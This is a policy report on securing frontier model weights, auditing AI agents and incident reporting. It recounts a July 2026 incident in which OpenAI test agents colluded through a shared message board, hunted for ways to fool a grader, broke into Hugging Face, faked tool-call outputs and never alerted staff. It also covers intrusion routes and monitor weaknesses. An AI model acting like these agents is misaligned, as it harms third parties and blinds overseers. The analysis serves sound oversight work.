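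A rival can copy a model without breaking in, by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Guarding the weights doesn't prevent this, because the answers are what the company sells. Developers can defend against it by checking customers' identities and watching for odd patterns of use. Requiring secure weights before the pause is lifted therefore protects only part of what a rival could take.

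### An attacker for each level

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. They sorted attackers into five grades by the people, time and money behind an operation. Each security level is the defence that should usually defeat attackers of the matching grade.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the operation | Typical defences |
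|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 | Updated software, passwords, basic access rules |
| SL2 | A professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Stronger logins, monitoring, routine break-in tests |
| SL3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million | Few copies of the weights, few people with access, checks on staff |
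| SL4 | A leading state agency on ordinary business | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated networks, tight limits on outgoing data, protected chips |
| SL5 | A top state agency on one of its highest priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Purpose-built sites and hardware, vetted staff, vetted suppliers |

The budgets understate what a state can do, since it can also use spies and hacking tools it already has. The claim for SL5 is also weaker than for the other levels, because SL5 defences only have to be plausibly able to stop the attack. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues thought no developer could yet reach SL5, and they expected doing so to require help from national security agencies.

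The report's 38 methods of attack fall into nine categories, according to *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Some are familiar to any company, such as exploiting a known flaw before someone patches it, or using an employee's stolen password. Others have little to do with computers. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* mentions bribery, extortion, getting an agent hired, hiding a portable device in the building, and a military takeover. The RAND team estimated how feasible each method was for each grade of attacker, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

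Those estimates date from 2024, and AI agents have since taken over some of the attackers' work. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, notes that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's coding tool against roughly 30 organisations in 2025. If $10,000 now buys an attack that used to cost $1 million, a developer can drop from SL3 to SL2 without any change to its security. A rule that names a level should therefore require reassessment about once a year, against attackers who use the best available models.

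### What developers have promised

Google DeepMind adopted RAND's scale most directly. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons, and SL4 for a model that could fully automate the work of a team of AI researchers. The company recommended these levels for the whole field and said one company's precautions would do much less good if others didn't take them too.

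In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter security with Claude Opus 4. The company described more than 100 security measures, including limits on outgoing data, meant to stop criminal groups and similar attackers. The standard did not cover the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. RAND's SL3 includes protection against insiders, so Anthropic's standard fell short of that level in at least one respect. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 came closer to a conditional pause. If a model reached a "critical" level of ability, OpenAI would halt its development until the company had specified adequate safeguards and security.

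These are the companies' accounts of their own plans, and outsiders have published much less about how well the defences work. *Security*, a May 2025 talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own laptops, though this was likely to end. A developer with copies on laptops would struggle to meet SL3, since it can't guard everywhere its employees take them.

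Security experts are turning the levels into checklists that an assessor could use. The programme of a July 2026 workshop at NIST (2026), the US standards agency, included a RAND talk on an SL3 standard and another on an SL5 standard. The following month NIST published a draft on AI data centres. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a legal alert, describes the draft as an analysis of threats and gaps with basic recommendations, so it is still some way from a pass-or-fail test for developers.

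The SL5 work comes from a nonprofit that started in March 2025. SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) contains 43 controls that add to NIST's general catalogue of security measures, and aims for protection against states by 2028 or 2029. This first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because a developer has to plan those years ahead. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the participants include AI companies, data centre operators and chip suppliers. They know what is practical, but they would also have to pay to meet the standard.

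Some of the necessary hardware doesn't exist yet. The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture* points out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for part of their protection, and that commercial chipmakers don't design their chips to withstand an attacker with physical access. Current designs also can't stop an attacker from combining permitted operations to smuggle data out.

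### How Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems

On 26 October 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that Cathedral, a security start-up then months old, had used AI agents to get into Anthropic's internal systems within 12 hours. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to find and report security flaws.

The agents got in through other companies' software that Anthropic uses for sales, personnel and administration. Chowdhary reports that they reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and messages in which employees discussed advanced models. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Post*'s story, adds that the systems held some business contact details and basic user account records. Anthropic says the agents didn't reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations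 with Claude.

The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says Cathedral first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed, which makes the 12 hours less impressive. It also says its monitoring noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral replies that it looked at as little data as possible. Each company has something to gain from its version. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that investors value Cathedral at $1.4 billion and that at least three federal agencies use its services.

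Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the *Post*. He thought the problem was real and common, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. That seems fair, since the route was foreseeable: RAND's list of supply chain attacks includes "services and equipment the organization uses."

The intrusion shows that a small outside team can get into the ordinary office systems of a leading developer. It is weak evidence about the defences around the weights, in either direction, because it didn't test them. A developer should assume that spies can also get into its office systems, and build defences around its weights that hold even then. Access to office systems could also help spies prepare a second attack. Messages about models may reveal training methods, and salary data would help a spy choose whom to bribe.

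### The charge against an OpenAI engineer

Earlier that month, the FBI had arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room around 28 September. The charge, using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, carries a maximum of five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026).

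Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the complaint against an OpenAI engineer. Staff found the encrypted device in a conference room on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the television. The engineer had no permission to enter the room, where executives often discussed unpublished research and product plans. In the weeks before, he had allegedly used a workplace tool to ask where executives and outside partners met. After finding the device, OpenAI put a camera in the room, and it recorded him looking behind the television on 5 October, as ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports. OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

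Nobody has publicly established what the recordings were for. In an October filing, prosecutors said that a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit the engineer, a Saudi citizen, for an AI project there, and a judge kept him in custody (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial*, 2026). But he is not charged with working for a government. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026) reports that the judge agreed on 24 November to release him on a $1 million bond. His lawyer had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as a foreign agent, and prosecutors answered that their investigation wasn't over.

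If the allegations are true, OpenAI found the device after about two days, which is quick, but the room had no camera. An insider doesn't have to break in or guess where the important meetings are. The case also shows why a developer can protect its weights well and still lose its methods. Compressed speech takes about two kilobytes a second, so eight hours of meetings, which could include the idea that made a large model work, fit into less than 60 megabytes, a tiny fraction of the size of the model itself.

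In an earlier case, the Justice Department announced charges in March 2024 against Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, for moving confidential files on AI technology to a personal account while secretly connected to Chinese companies. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026. Those files, too, were about how to build and run AI systems and weren't a finished model.

### A limit on outgoing data

The size of model weights makes them harder to steal. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A thief could send it out in about 28 hours over a connection that carries 10 megabytes a second. If the developer lets only one gigabyte a day leave the machines that hold the weights, the same theft takes 1,000 days.

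By then the model would be worth much less. At the rate of progress MIRI's researchers assume, after 1,000 days a rival could train an equally good model with about a twentieth of the original computation. The developer would also have nearly three years to notice the theft. A thief discovered after 30 days would have 3% of the weights, which is close to useless.

The real margin is smaller. Thieves can compress the weights from eight bits per parameter to four, and the theft then takes 500 days. If the developer keeps copies at five sites and each is allowed to send out one gigabyte a day, thieves who control all five can take a different part from each and finish in 100 days.

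A strict limit also interferes with business. If an average answer is four kilobytes long, one gigabyte a day is enough for 250,000 answers, and a popular chatbot sends many more. A developer can keep the tightest limit for research machines and let machines that serve customers send only text that passes through a checked channel. But it sometimes has to move whole models between sites, and thieves will look for that exception. The draft SL5 standard would put large transfers on physical drives. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* concedes that this could rule out training one model across distant data centres unless engineers can secure the network links.

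The limit also doesn't stop anyone from carrying the weights out of the building on a pocket-sized drive, which can hold a terabyte. An administrator with the right permissions could raise the limit for a night. Training methods are small enough to send out easily under the limit. So are the answers needed for distillation, because 16 million answers of four kilobytes total 64 gigabytes, and customers are supposed to receive them. An intruder, or the model itself, could also misuse the model on the developer's own chips without moving the weights.

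### Cost, delay and the power of states

Good security slows research. Engineers who could once copy a model to their own machine have to ask a colleague for approval, or work on a network with no internet access. Responding to an alarm is also expensive. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that the cost of idle chips makes it harder to decide when to shut a system down. At $2 per chip-hour, stopping 100,000 chips for a 12-hour investigation costs $2.4 million, so a manager might keep them running and gamble that the alarm is false.

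As with outside testing, a common rule would keep careful developers from losing ground to their rivals. Nevo argues that market forces won't produce enough security by themselves. A developer whose model is stolen loses some sales, but the thief may use the model to attack other people, so the developer will spend less on protection than the public would want. A common rule doesn't help against competitors abroad, but they gain much more from a stolen model than from a few weeks of delay.

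Construction time is a harder problem. Guarded buildings and special chips take years, and the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 depends on work already being under way. A pause that waited for SL5 would last at least until then. Supporters of a long pause might like that, but others would consider the condition impossible to meet and press the government to drop it or declare it met on weak evidence. A shorter pause could still be useful if developers used it for construction, since they wouldn't be under pressure to launch a new model every few months.

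Some critics doubt that a private firm can ever keep a secret from a determined state, and the history of intelligence agencies supports them. The US National Security Agency lost a huge number of documents to one contractor in 2013, and in 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish the agency's hacking tools. Security measures can't guarantee that such attackers will be stopped for years, but they can force them to spend more money, take longer and risk valuable agents. Even a large state can run only a few operations at the scale of SL5. Developers would also need things that only a government has, such as intelligence about foreign spies and the power to vet staff thoroughly.

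### Models that anyone can download

Weight security protects only weights that are still secret. Some developers publish theirs, and then anyone can download the model, remove its safeguards with a little extra training, and keep it forever. A pause can't undo publication. It can stop developers in participating countries from building on published models, but a run that improves an existing model may use too little computation to reach any legal threshold.

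Published models also limit what security can achieve, because a thief gains only the difference between the stolen model and the best free one. If open models trail secret ones by nine months, stealing a year-old model is pointless. During a pause that covers only large training runs, developers could keep improving open models below the threshold, and the gap would shrink. If the pause lasted long enough, companies might spend heavily to guard models that have free equivalents. A pause therefore has to cover publication as well as training for weight security to matter.

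Publishing weights lets independent researchers study a model closely without a company's permission, lets hospitals use it without sending patients' records elsewhere, and frees small firms from depending on a few large ones. Most published models are also too weak to justify a pause, so an outright ban on publication would be excessive. A better rule would treat publication as a separate decision, because it can't be reversed, and require testers to examine the model after removing its safeguards and giving it extra training on dangerous tasks. If it still can't do serious harm, the developer may publish it. The same test should apply to later versions, since a series of small improvements can add up to a dangerous model.

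### Which level to require, and how to check it

Unlike most of the other conditions, weight security can't wait until the end of a pause, because thieves can steal existing models on the first day. Every developer with a covered model should have to reach SL3 soon after the pause begins, or take the model offline until it does. SL3 is demanding, but developers can reach it with existing technology, and it covers threats from insiders.

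SL3 isn't enough to restart training, because the thieves who matter most are those the pause doesn't bind, and foreign states are the most capable of them. A reasonable condition for lifting the pause would be SL4 for any developer that wants to train a model more capable than those that existed when the pause began. SL5 would apply to models with abilities, such as automating AI research, that might make stealing them one of a state's highest priorities. This would let some work resume before 2029 while delaying the most valuable models until the strongest protection is in place.

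An assessor can check part of this from documents and a site visit, including how many copies of the weights exist, who can open them, and whether the limit on outgoing data works. For the upper levels, the assessor could borrow inspection methods from defence. The *SL5 Control Catalog* starts from the Defense Department's rules for cloud services that hold secret information, and officials already inspect commercial data centres under those rules. Such an inspection shows that the developer has installed the defences, but not that they would stop an attack.

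RAND's definitions suggest how to test a claimed security level, because they describe the attacker. To test a claim of SL3, a government could give ten experts several months and up to $1 million to steal a decoy, a file of random numbers as large as the real weights and stored under the same protection. Some of the testers should start with an ordinary employee's account, and all should be free to go through suppliers. They should agree in advance to record everything they do, to avoid a dispute like the one between Anthropic and Cathedral. A test of SL4 would need about 100 people and up to $10 million. That is expensive for a security test, but it is only about 7% of the $140 million that a run of 10^26 operations would cost at the prices assumed earlier.

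Nobody can stage a billion-dollar attack to test SL5, so any claim to that level will rest on inspection, smaller tests and the judgement of intelligence agencies. The assessor should state this limitation in the certificate. The detailed results have to stay confidential because a list of weaknesses would help attackers, but the public can learn the level, the date and the assessor's name. Evaluators who work with the weights should follow the same rules as employees.

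Between tests, the assessor depends on the developer's records of who opened the weights and where each copy went. An insider with an administrator's account may be able to delete those records.

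## Audit logs: the records behind the OpenAI–Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the production servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They also gained administrator control of an internal OpenAI system that held part of the record of their behaviour. Investigators could still reconstruct most of what happened because OpenAI had kept long transcripts of the agents' work, but some parts were missing and the agents had falsified others.

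### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string. The instructions prohibited any other route. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July, with the filters that block dangerous hacking requests switched off. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

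Many of the exercises had no solution. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) notes that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. OpenAI had intended to isolate each agent from the others and from the internet, but the agents all shared an internal store of software packages, and on 8 July some began leaving messages in it. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

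The agents soon worked out how to produce the secret strings without doing the exercises. Submitting the strings would have been enough, because OpenAI's grader checked nothing else. In their written reasoning, however, the agents assumed that a second grader would read their transcripts and reject any string they had obtained the wrong way. No such grader existed, but they spent days looking for ways to fool it, and attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how it worked.

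On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face logins exposed online. The next day agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and in less than 13 hours they had administrator access to several groups of machines. They took more logins, some private data and four private code repositories before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. About 700 agents took part. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but carried on. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did.

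### How people noticed

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, and staff traced it to agents that were using the package store as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had knocked out the store, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. Staff rebuilt the store, and hacking tests resumed two days later. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet recognise the significance of the message board.

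Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, when the AI software that sorts its security alerts connected several of them. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, but the company did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, another alarm led OpenAI's staff to look into ExploitGym again. A day later, they found Hugging Face logins among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of those logins and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own records.

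Nine days had passed since the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face could see what its attacker was doing but didn't know who it was. OpenAI had the transcripts but had not connected them with the attack until the two companies compared records.

OpenAI has since connected its alarms to AI monitors that read its models' reasoning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying finding, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

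### What METR could reconstruct

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI did not pay them, but it let them use about $400,000 worth of model access. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and raw reasoning, and from a copy of the message board, which held 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files.

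OpenAI first selected about 285 transcripts that showed signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, METR drew random messages from the board and tried to trace their authors. Most came from agents outside the set. OpenAI repeated the test and estimated that the set covered about 30% of the messages. It then supplied the transcripts that matched a simple search for the board's address. In this larger set, METR traced 93 of 100 random messages to a specific action and about six more to a likely author. If 5% of all messages had come from agents outside this larger set, METR would have had a result that good only about 4% of the time. The test could not detect agents that never used the board.

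Even the larger set had gaps. The transcripts gave rough start and end times but not the times of individual actions, so METR estimated those from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. System resets had erased the records of an estimated 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board, and some transcripts broke off early. METR saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the package store and the agents' earlier messages were lost with it.

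At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false records of tool calls (the requests a model sends to other software). In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print REAL, but the recorded output is SPOOFTEST. The agents had found ways to replace a command's output, and later to run a different command from the one in the transcript. METR found only small, obvious trials of these methods, and warned that skilled use would be harder to spot. METR learned of the falsified calls only on its third visit.

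OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, yet METR found false outputs in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both could be right if OpenAI means edits to stored logs, since METR found no successful edits of that kind. Neither report explains the difference. If the monitors read the same transcripts as METR, an output faked by an agent could trigger an alarm or prevent one.

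The copy of the message board may also be unreliable. OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had taken administrator control of the machines hosting the board. METR found no sign that the agents had deleted or changed messages, but could not rule it out.

METR had to ask OpenAI for each dataset, and it could not question the main model because OpenAI had locked it away. METR read the transcripts unredacted but could publish no more than 30 verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning. The agreed questions excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its response and how training had produced the behaviour, so the public has only OpenAI's account of those subjects.

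### What a log has to contain

| Record | What it should include | Reason from the July case |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact weights, standing instructions and active safeguards | GPT-5.6 Sol ran with fewer safeguards than the public version |
| Instructions | The task and any messages from other agents | Agents carried out assignments that other agents had posted |
| Tool calls | Commands, results and exact times | Agents faked results, and METR had to estimate times |
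| Permissions | A separate identity for each agent and every change in its access | Many test runs shared one login |
| Human approvals | Who decided, what they knew and why | Staff let a test continue on 27 June and restarted testing on 7 July |
| Training runs | Tasks, rewards and the model's behaviour | OpenAI found that training had rewarded similar cheating |
| Computing use | Chips, hours and the limit set for each run | Agents that could work for longer joined the board more often |

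A machine that the agent can't reach should record its tool calls. Two records are better still, one from the machine that sends a command and one from the machine that receives it, because if a call were faked, the two wouldn't match.

Companies may be more reluctant to record human approvals, since those entries can embarrass managers. OpenAI's report includes the advice of 27 June but not the reasons for it, so outsiders can't tell whether the staff on call lacked information or misjudged the information they had.

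Training records matter because the problems began long before the test, and an inspector who receives logs only for finished models would miss those early problems. The first file an agent is known to have written to the package store dates from 20 April, and the first message to other agents dates from 12 May. OpenAI reviewed past training runs and found that agents had sometimes earned rewards for cheating or for breaking into the systems around them.

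Investigators also need a way to find the important entries. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to systematically log cases in which agents clearly violate the intentions of their developers and users, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth.

### How a log can show later changes

A developer can protect a log with a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same hash.

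In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the one before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, H is the hash function, and h_i is the resulting hash. Suppose an administrator secretly changes entry 500 in a log of 1,000. Hash 500 no longer matches the entry. Recomputing hash 500 changes hash 501, which changes hash 502, and so on to the end of the log.

The administrator can recompute all 501 hashes in a fraction of a second, so a chain that stays inside the company proves little. It becomes useful when the developer regularly sends the latest hash to an outsider, such as a regulator. The hash is 32 bytes long and doesn't reveal what is in the log, but it will no longer match the log if somebody rewrites an earlier entry. A new entry can still be rewritten undetected until the next hash is sent, so a developer that sends one every minute gives an intruder less than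 a minute to do it.

Checking a single entry in a long chain can mean recomputing a million hashes. A tree of hashes, or Merkle tree, avoids this. The developer hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one hash remains at the top. An inspector who has the top hash can confirm an entry by combining its hash with its neighbour's, then combining the result with the neighbouring hash at each higher level. Because 2^20 is 1,048,576, checking one entry among a million takes about 20 neighbouring hashes, or 640 bytes. Checking one of the 1.2 million entries on the agents' message board would take 21. Web browsers already use this kind of tree to check public logs of the certificates that identify websites.

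A log should also show who submitted each entry. After one agent at OpenAI accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys and sent 429 signed messages whose authorship others could verify. METR saw one agent act on a signed message without checking the signature, a mistake that human inspectors can also make.

These methods prove that nobody has changed an entry since the outsider received the hash, but not that the entry was true. If OpenAI had chained its transcripts, for example, the chain would have preserved the word SPOOFTEST.

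A valid chain can also be incomplete, because a developer can leave a whole machine out of the log. If a reset erased entries when an outsider already held a later hash, the inspector would know that something was missing but could not recover it. The best protection against false or missing entries is a second record kept by someone with different interests, such as the one Hugging Face kept.

### What European law requires

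The EU's AI Act contains the main existing duty to keep AI logs. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score borrowers or serve as safety parts of regulated products. These systems must automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Suppliers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

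The Act leaves the exact contents of the logs to the supplier for most high-risk systems. But if a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, its logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

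The Act's logging rules will cover very little of a developer's internal work on frontier models. They apply to a company that screens its own job applicants with a high-risk system, but testing a model's hacking skills isn't a high-risk use under the Act. Most such work is probably also exempt as research and testing before release. OpenAI's July tests would almost certainly not have been covered even if the logging rules had already been in force. Developers of general-purpose models must separately document how much computation went into training, but that is a total for the finished model and doesn't record what happened during training.

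The six-month minimum would have covered the events from April to July, but it would be far too short for a slow theft of model weights, which could take 1,000 days under a strict limit on outgoing data. Developers coming out of a pause should keep a model's records for as long as anyone holds its weights, and for some years afterwards.

### A log of computing power

A complete transcript of one model's work doesn't show whether the company is training another model on different chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) proposes a remedy called Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. Larsen and Dean write for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development.

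Under the proposal, a developer logs every job on its chips. Each entry lists the chip-hours used and, depending on the kind of job, details such as the user, the type of chip, the model, the data and whether the results feed into training. The developer then converts chip-hours from different types of chip into a common unit and sorts the jobs by purpose, using AI and human reviewers. It publishes the share of computing power that went to each purpose, and an independent auditor verifies the figures.

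In an example from Larsen and Dean, 64% of compute goes to research that makes models more capable, 19% to serving customers, 4% to filters against misuse and 4% to other research, while 7% is idle. They want disclosures like this to support a cap on research compute. An inspector would need the same information to enforce any pause on training, since a developer could obey the rules on some of its chips and hide what it does on the rest.

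Classifying the jobs as safety or capabilities research is harder than counting them. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) concludes that outsiders can detect and measure computing use more easily than they can tell the two kinds of research apart. Larsen and Dean would treat work as capabilities research if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer, but they admit they have no crisp definition. Once the label determines what a company may do, its managers have a strong reason to call their research safety work.

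Even a small share of chips reported as idle could hide large training runs. A developer with 100,000 chips that reports 7% as idle is claiming about 61 million unused chip-hours a year. At the speed assumed earlier for the cost of a training run, that is enough for almost nine runs of 10^25 operations. An auditor should compare the claim with electricity use, because busy chips draw far more power than idle ones.

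Cloud companies, which rent chips to developers, can supply a second record. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that they report each customer's total use twice a year to the US export control agency or to accredited auditors. They would calculate it from allocation and billing records by multiplying four numbers:

compute = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

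Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and an average utilisation of 40%. The run uses about 1.04 × 10^25 operations, just above the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. If the developer reports 30% utilisation, the total falls to 7.8 × 10^24 and the run appears legal. The rental invoice confirms the number of chips and the rental time but not the utilisation, so an auditor should measure utilisation directly or assume a high figure.

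When a developer owns its data centres, no cloud company has separate records to check against the developer's. An inspector could instead record the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) suggests. This would give raw evidence about declared machines, but the proposal doesn't cover finding undeclared ones. Inspectors would have to look for those through chip sales, electricity supplies and whistleblowers.

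### Privacy, trade secrets and volume

Customers tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, so a log that keeps every conversation for years would be a privacy risk. The developer can reduce the risk by putting only a hash of each conversation in the chain and storing the encrypted text separately, where it can be deleted on schedule without breaking the chain. The developer should add a random number to each text before hashing it, because otherwise somebody could guess a short message and check whether the hash matches. It would have to suspend deletions while an investigation is open.

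Developers can keep fuller logs of internal agents, and keep them for longer, because much of these agents' work involves no customer and so raises fewer privacy problems. These logs would also have helped most in July.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) tests CORDE, a system for customers who don't want even the operator to read their data. The model runs on hardware that shields its data, and a shared ledger records the disclosures that leave it. The evaluation measures how much CORDE slows an agent down and how much traffic the ledger can handle. The prototype ran one mid-sized model on a single AI chip, which is far below the scale at which a leading developer operates.

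Trade secrets create a similar conflict, because the transcripts that reveal misconduct also reveal how a company trains its models. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a way to check without reading everything. An inspector's device stores cryptographic fingerprints of a data centre's encrypted traffic. The inspector later picks outputs at random, and the developer has to show that a permitted computation predicts each one well. If 1% of the outputs came from forbidden work, 300 random checks would include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95).

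Random checks work better for enforcing a limit on computing use than for investigating an accident, because accident investigators need to read the transcripts themselves. As with evaluators' reports, the licensing office could receive the unredacted records and publish only its findings. METR's agreement shows that a company will let outsiders read unredacted transcripts when it controls what they publish. An office with the legal power to demand records would not have to negotiate for each batch.

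The transcripts are cheap to store but expensive to review. If they averaged five million tokens (the word fragments that models process) at four bytes each, all 1,300 would take up 26 gigabytes, less than many phones can hold. METR's use of OpenAI's models to read them cost about $300 per transcript, and at that price reviewing 30,000 agents would cost about $9 million. A developer that runs such large tests can afford this after a serious incident but not every day, so routine monitoring has to rely on cheaper scans that miss more.

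### When AI systems read the logs

People could not have read the July transcripts in time. Even if the transcripts had averaged only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would have needed more than 30 years to read them all. METR gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack.

The results needed a lot of correction. One reviewing agent left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR's first scan for deception missed the faked tool calls. When an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the reviewing agent's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed any lies.

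Safeguards on other companies' AI products also hindered the reviewers. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its log of more than 17,000 events with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen logins in-house. The analysis took hours instead of days. METR had similar trouble until OpenAI removed the filters for it. Investigators should arrange access to models that can analyse attack data in advance, because they need to work quickly after a break-in.

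People can estimate how much AI reviewers miss by giving the same logs to two different models. Suppose the first finds 96 altered transcripts and the second finds 80, with 64 on both lists. The first model found 64 of the second's 80, or 80%, so its 96 finds suggest a total of about 120. The two lists together contain 112, so about eight remain unfound. This works only if the models tend to miss different things. Two copies of the same model probably miss many of the same things, and models from different companies may also overlap in what they miss. People can also plant known examples in the logs and count how many each reviewer finds.

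### Testing the log before a restart

A pause gives developers time to build this equipment, and they should have to demonstrate that it works before the pause ends. The licensing office could stage a harmless incident inside a sealed copy of a developer's systems, involving several agents, a manager's approval, a few faked tool results and a stretch of deleted log entries. An outside team that hasn't seen the script would then have a week to establish which model acted, what it did and who let it continue, and to find the faked results and the deletion.

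During the exercise, the outside team should be able to search the logs itself. METR's work took three visits over 18 days partly because OpenAI had to choose and assemble the transcripts, and its first selection left out most of the relevant ones. The developer should also let one of its administrators and one of its most capable agents try to erase the evidence. The log isn't ready if either succeeds without the outside team noticing.

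## Incident reporting: California's SB 53 and the rules in New York and the EU

An audit log helps regulators only if they know there is something to look for. Incident reporting laws therefore require developers to report certain serious failures to an authority within a fixed time. California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first American law of this kind for frontier models and took effect on 1 January 2026. By August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, but SB 53 had not required any of them to report the break-ins.

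### What California requires

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 follows principles from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Newsom's request. The duty to report falls on anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, such as sending the state a summary, by default every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

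Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" under the Act. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The third is loss of control of a model that results in death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

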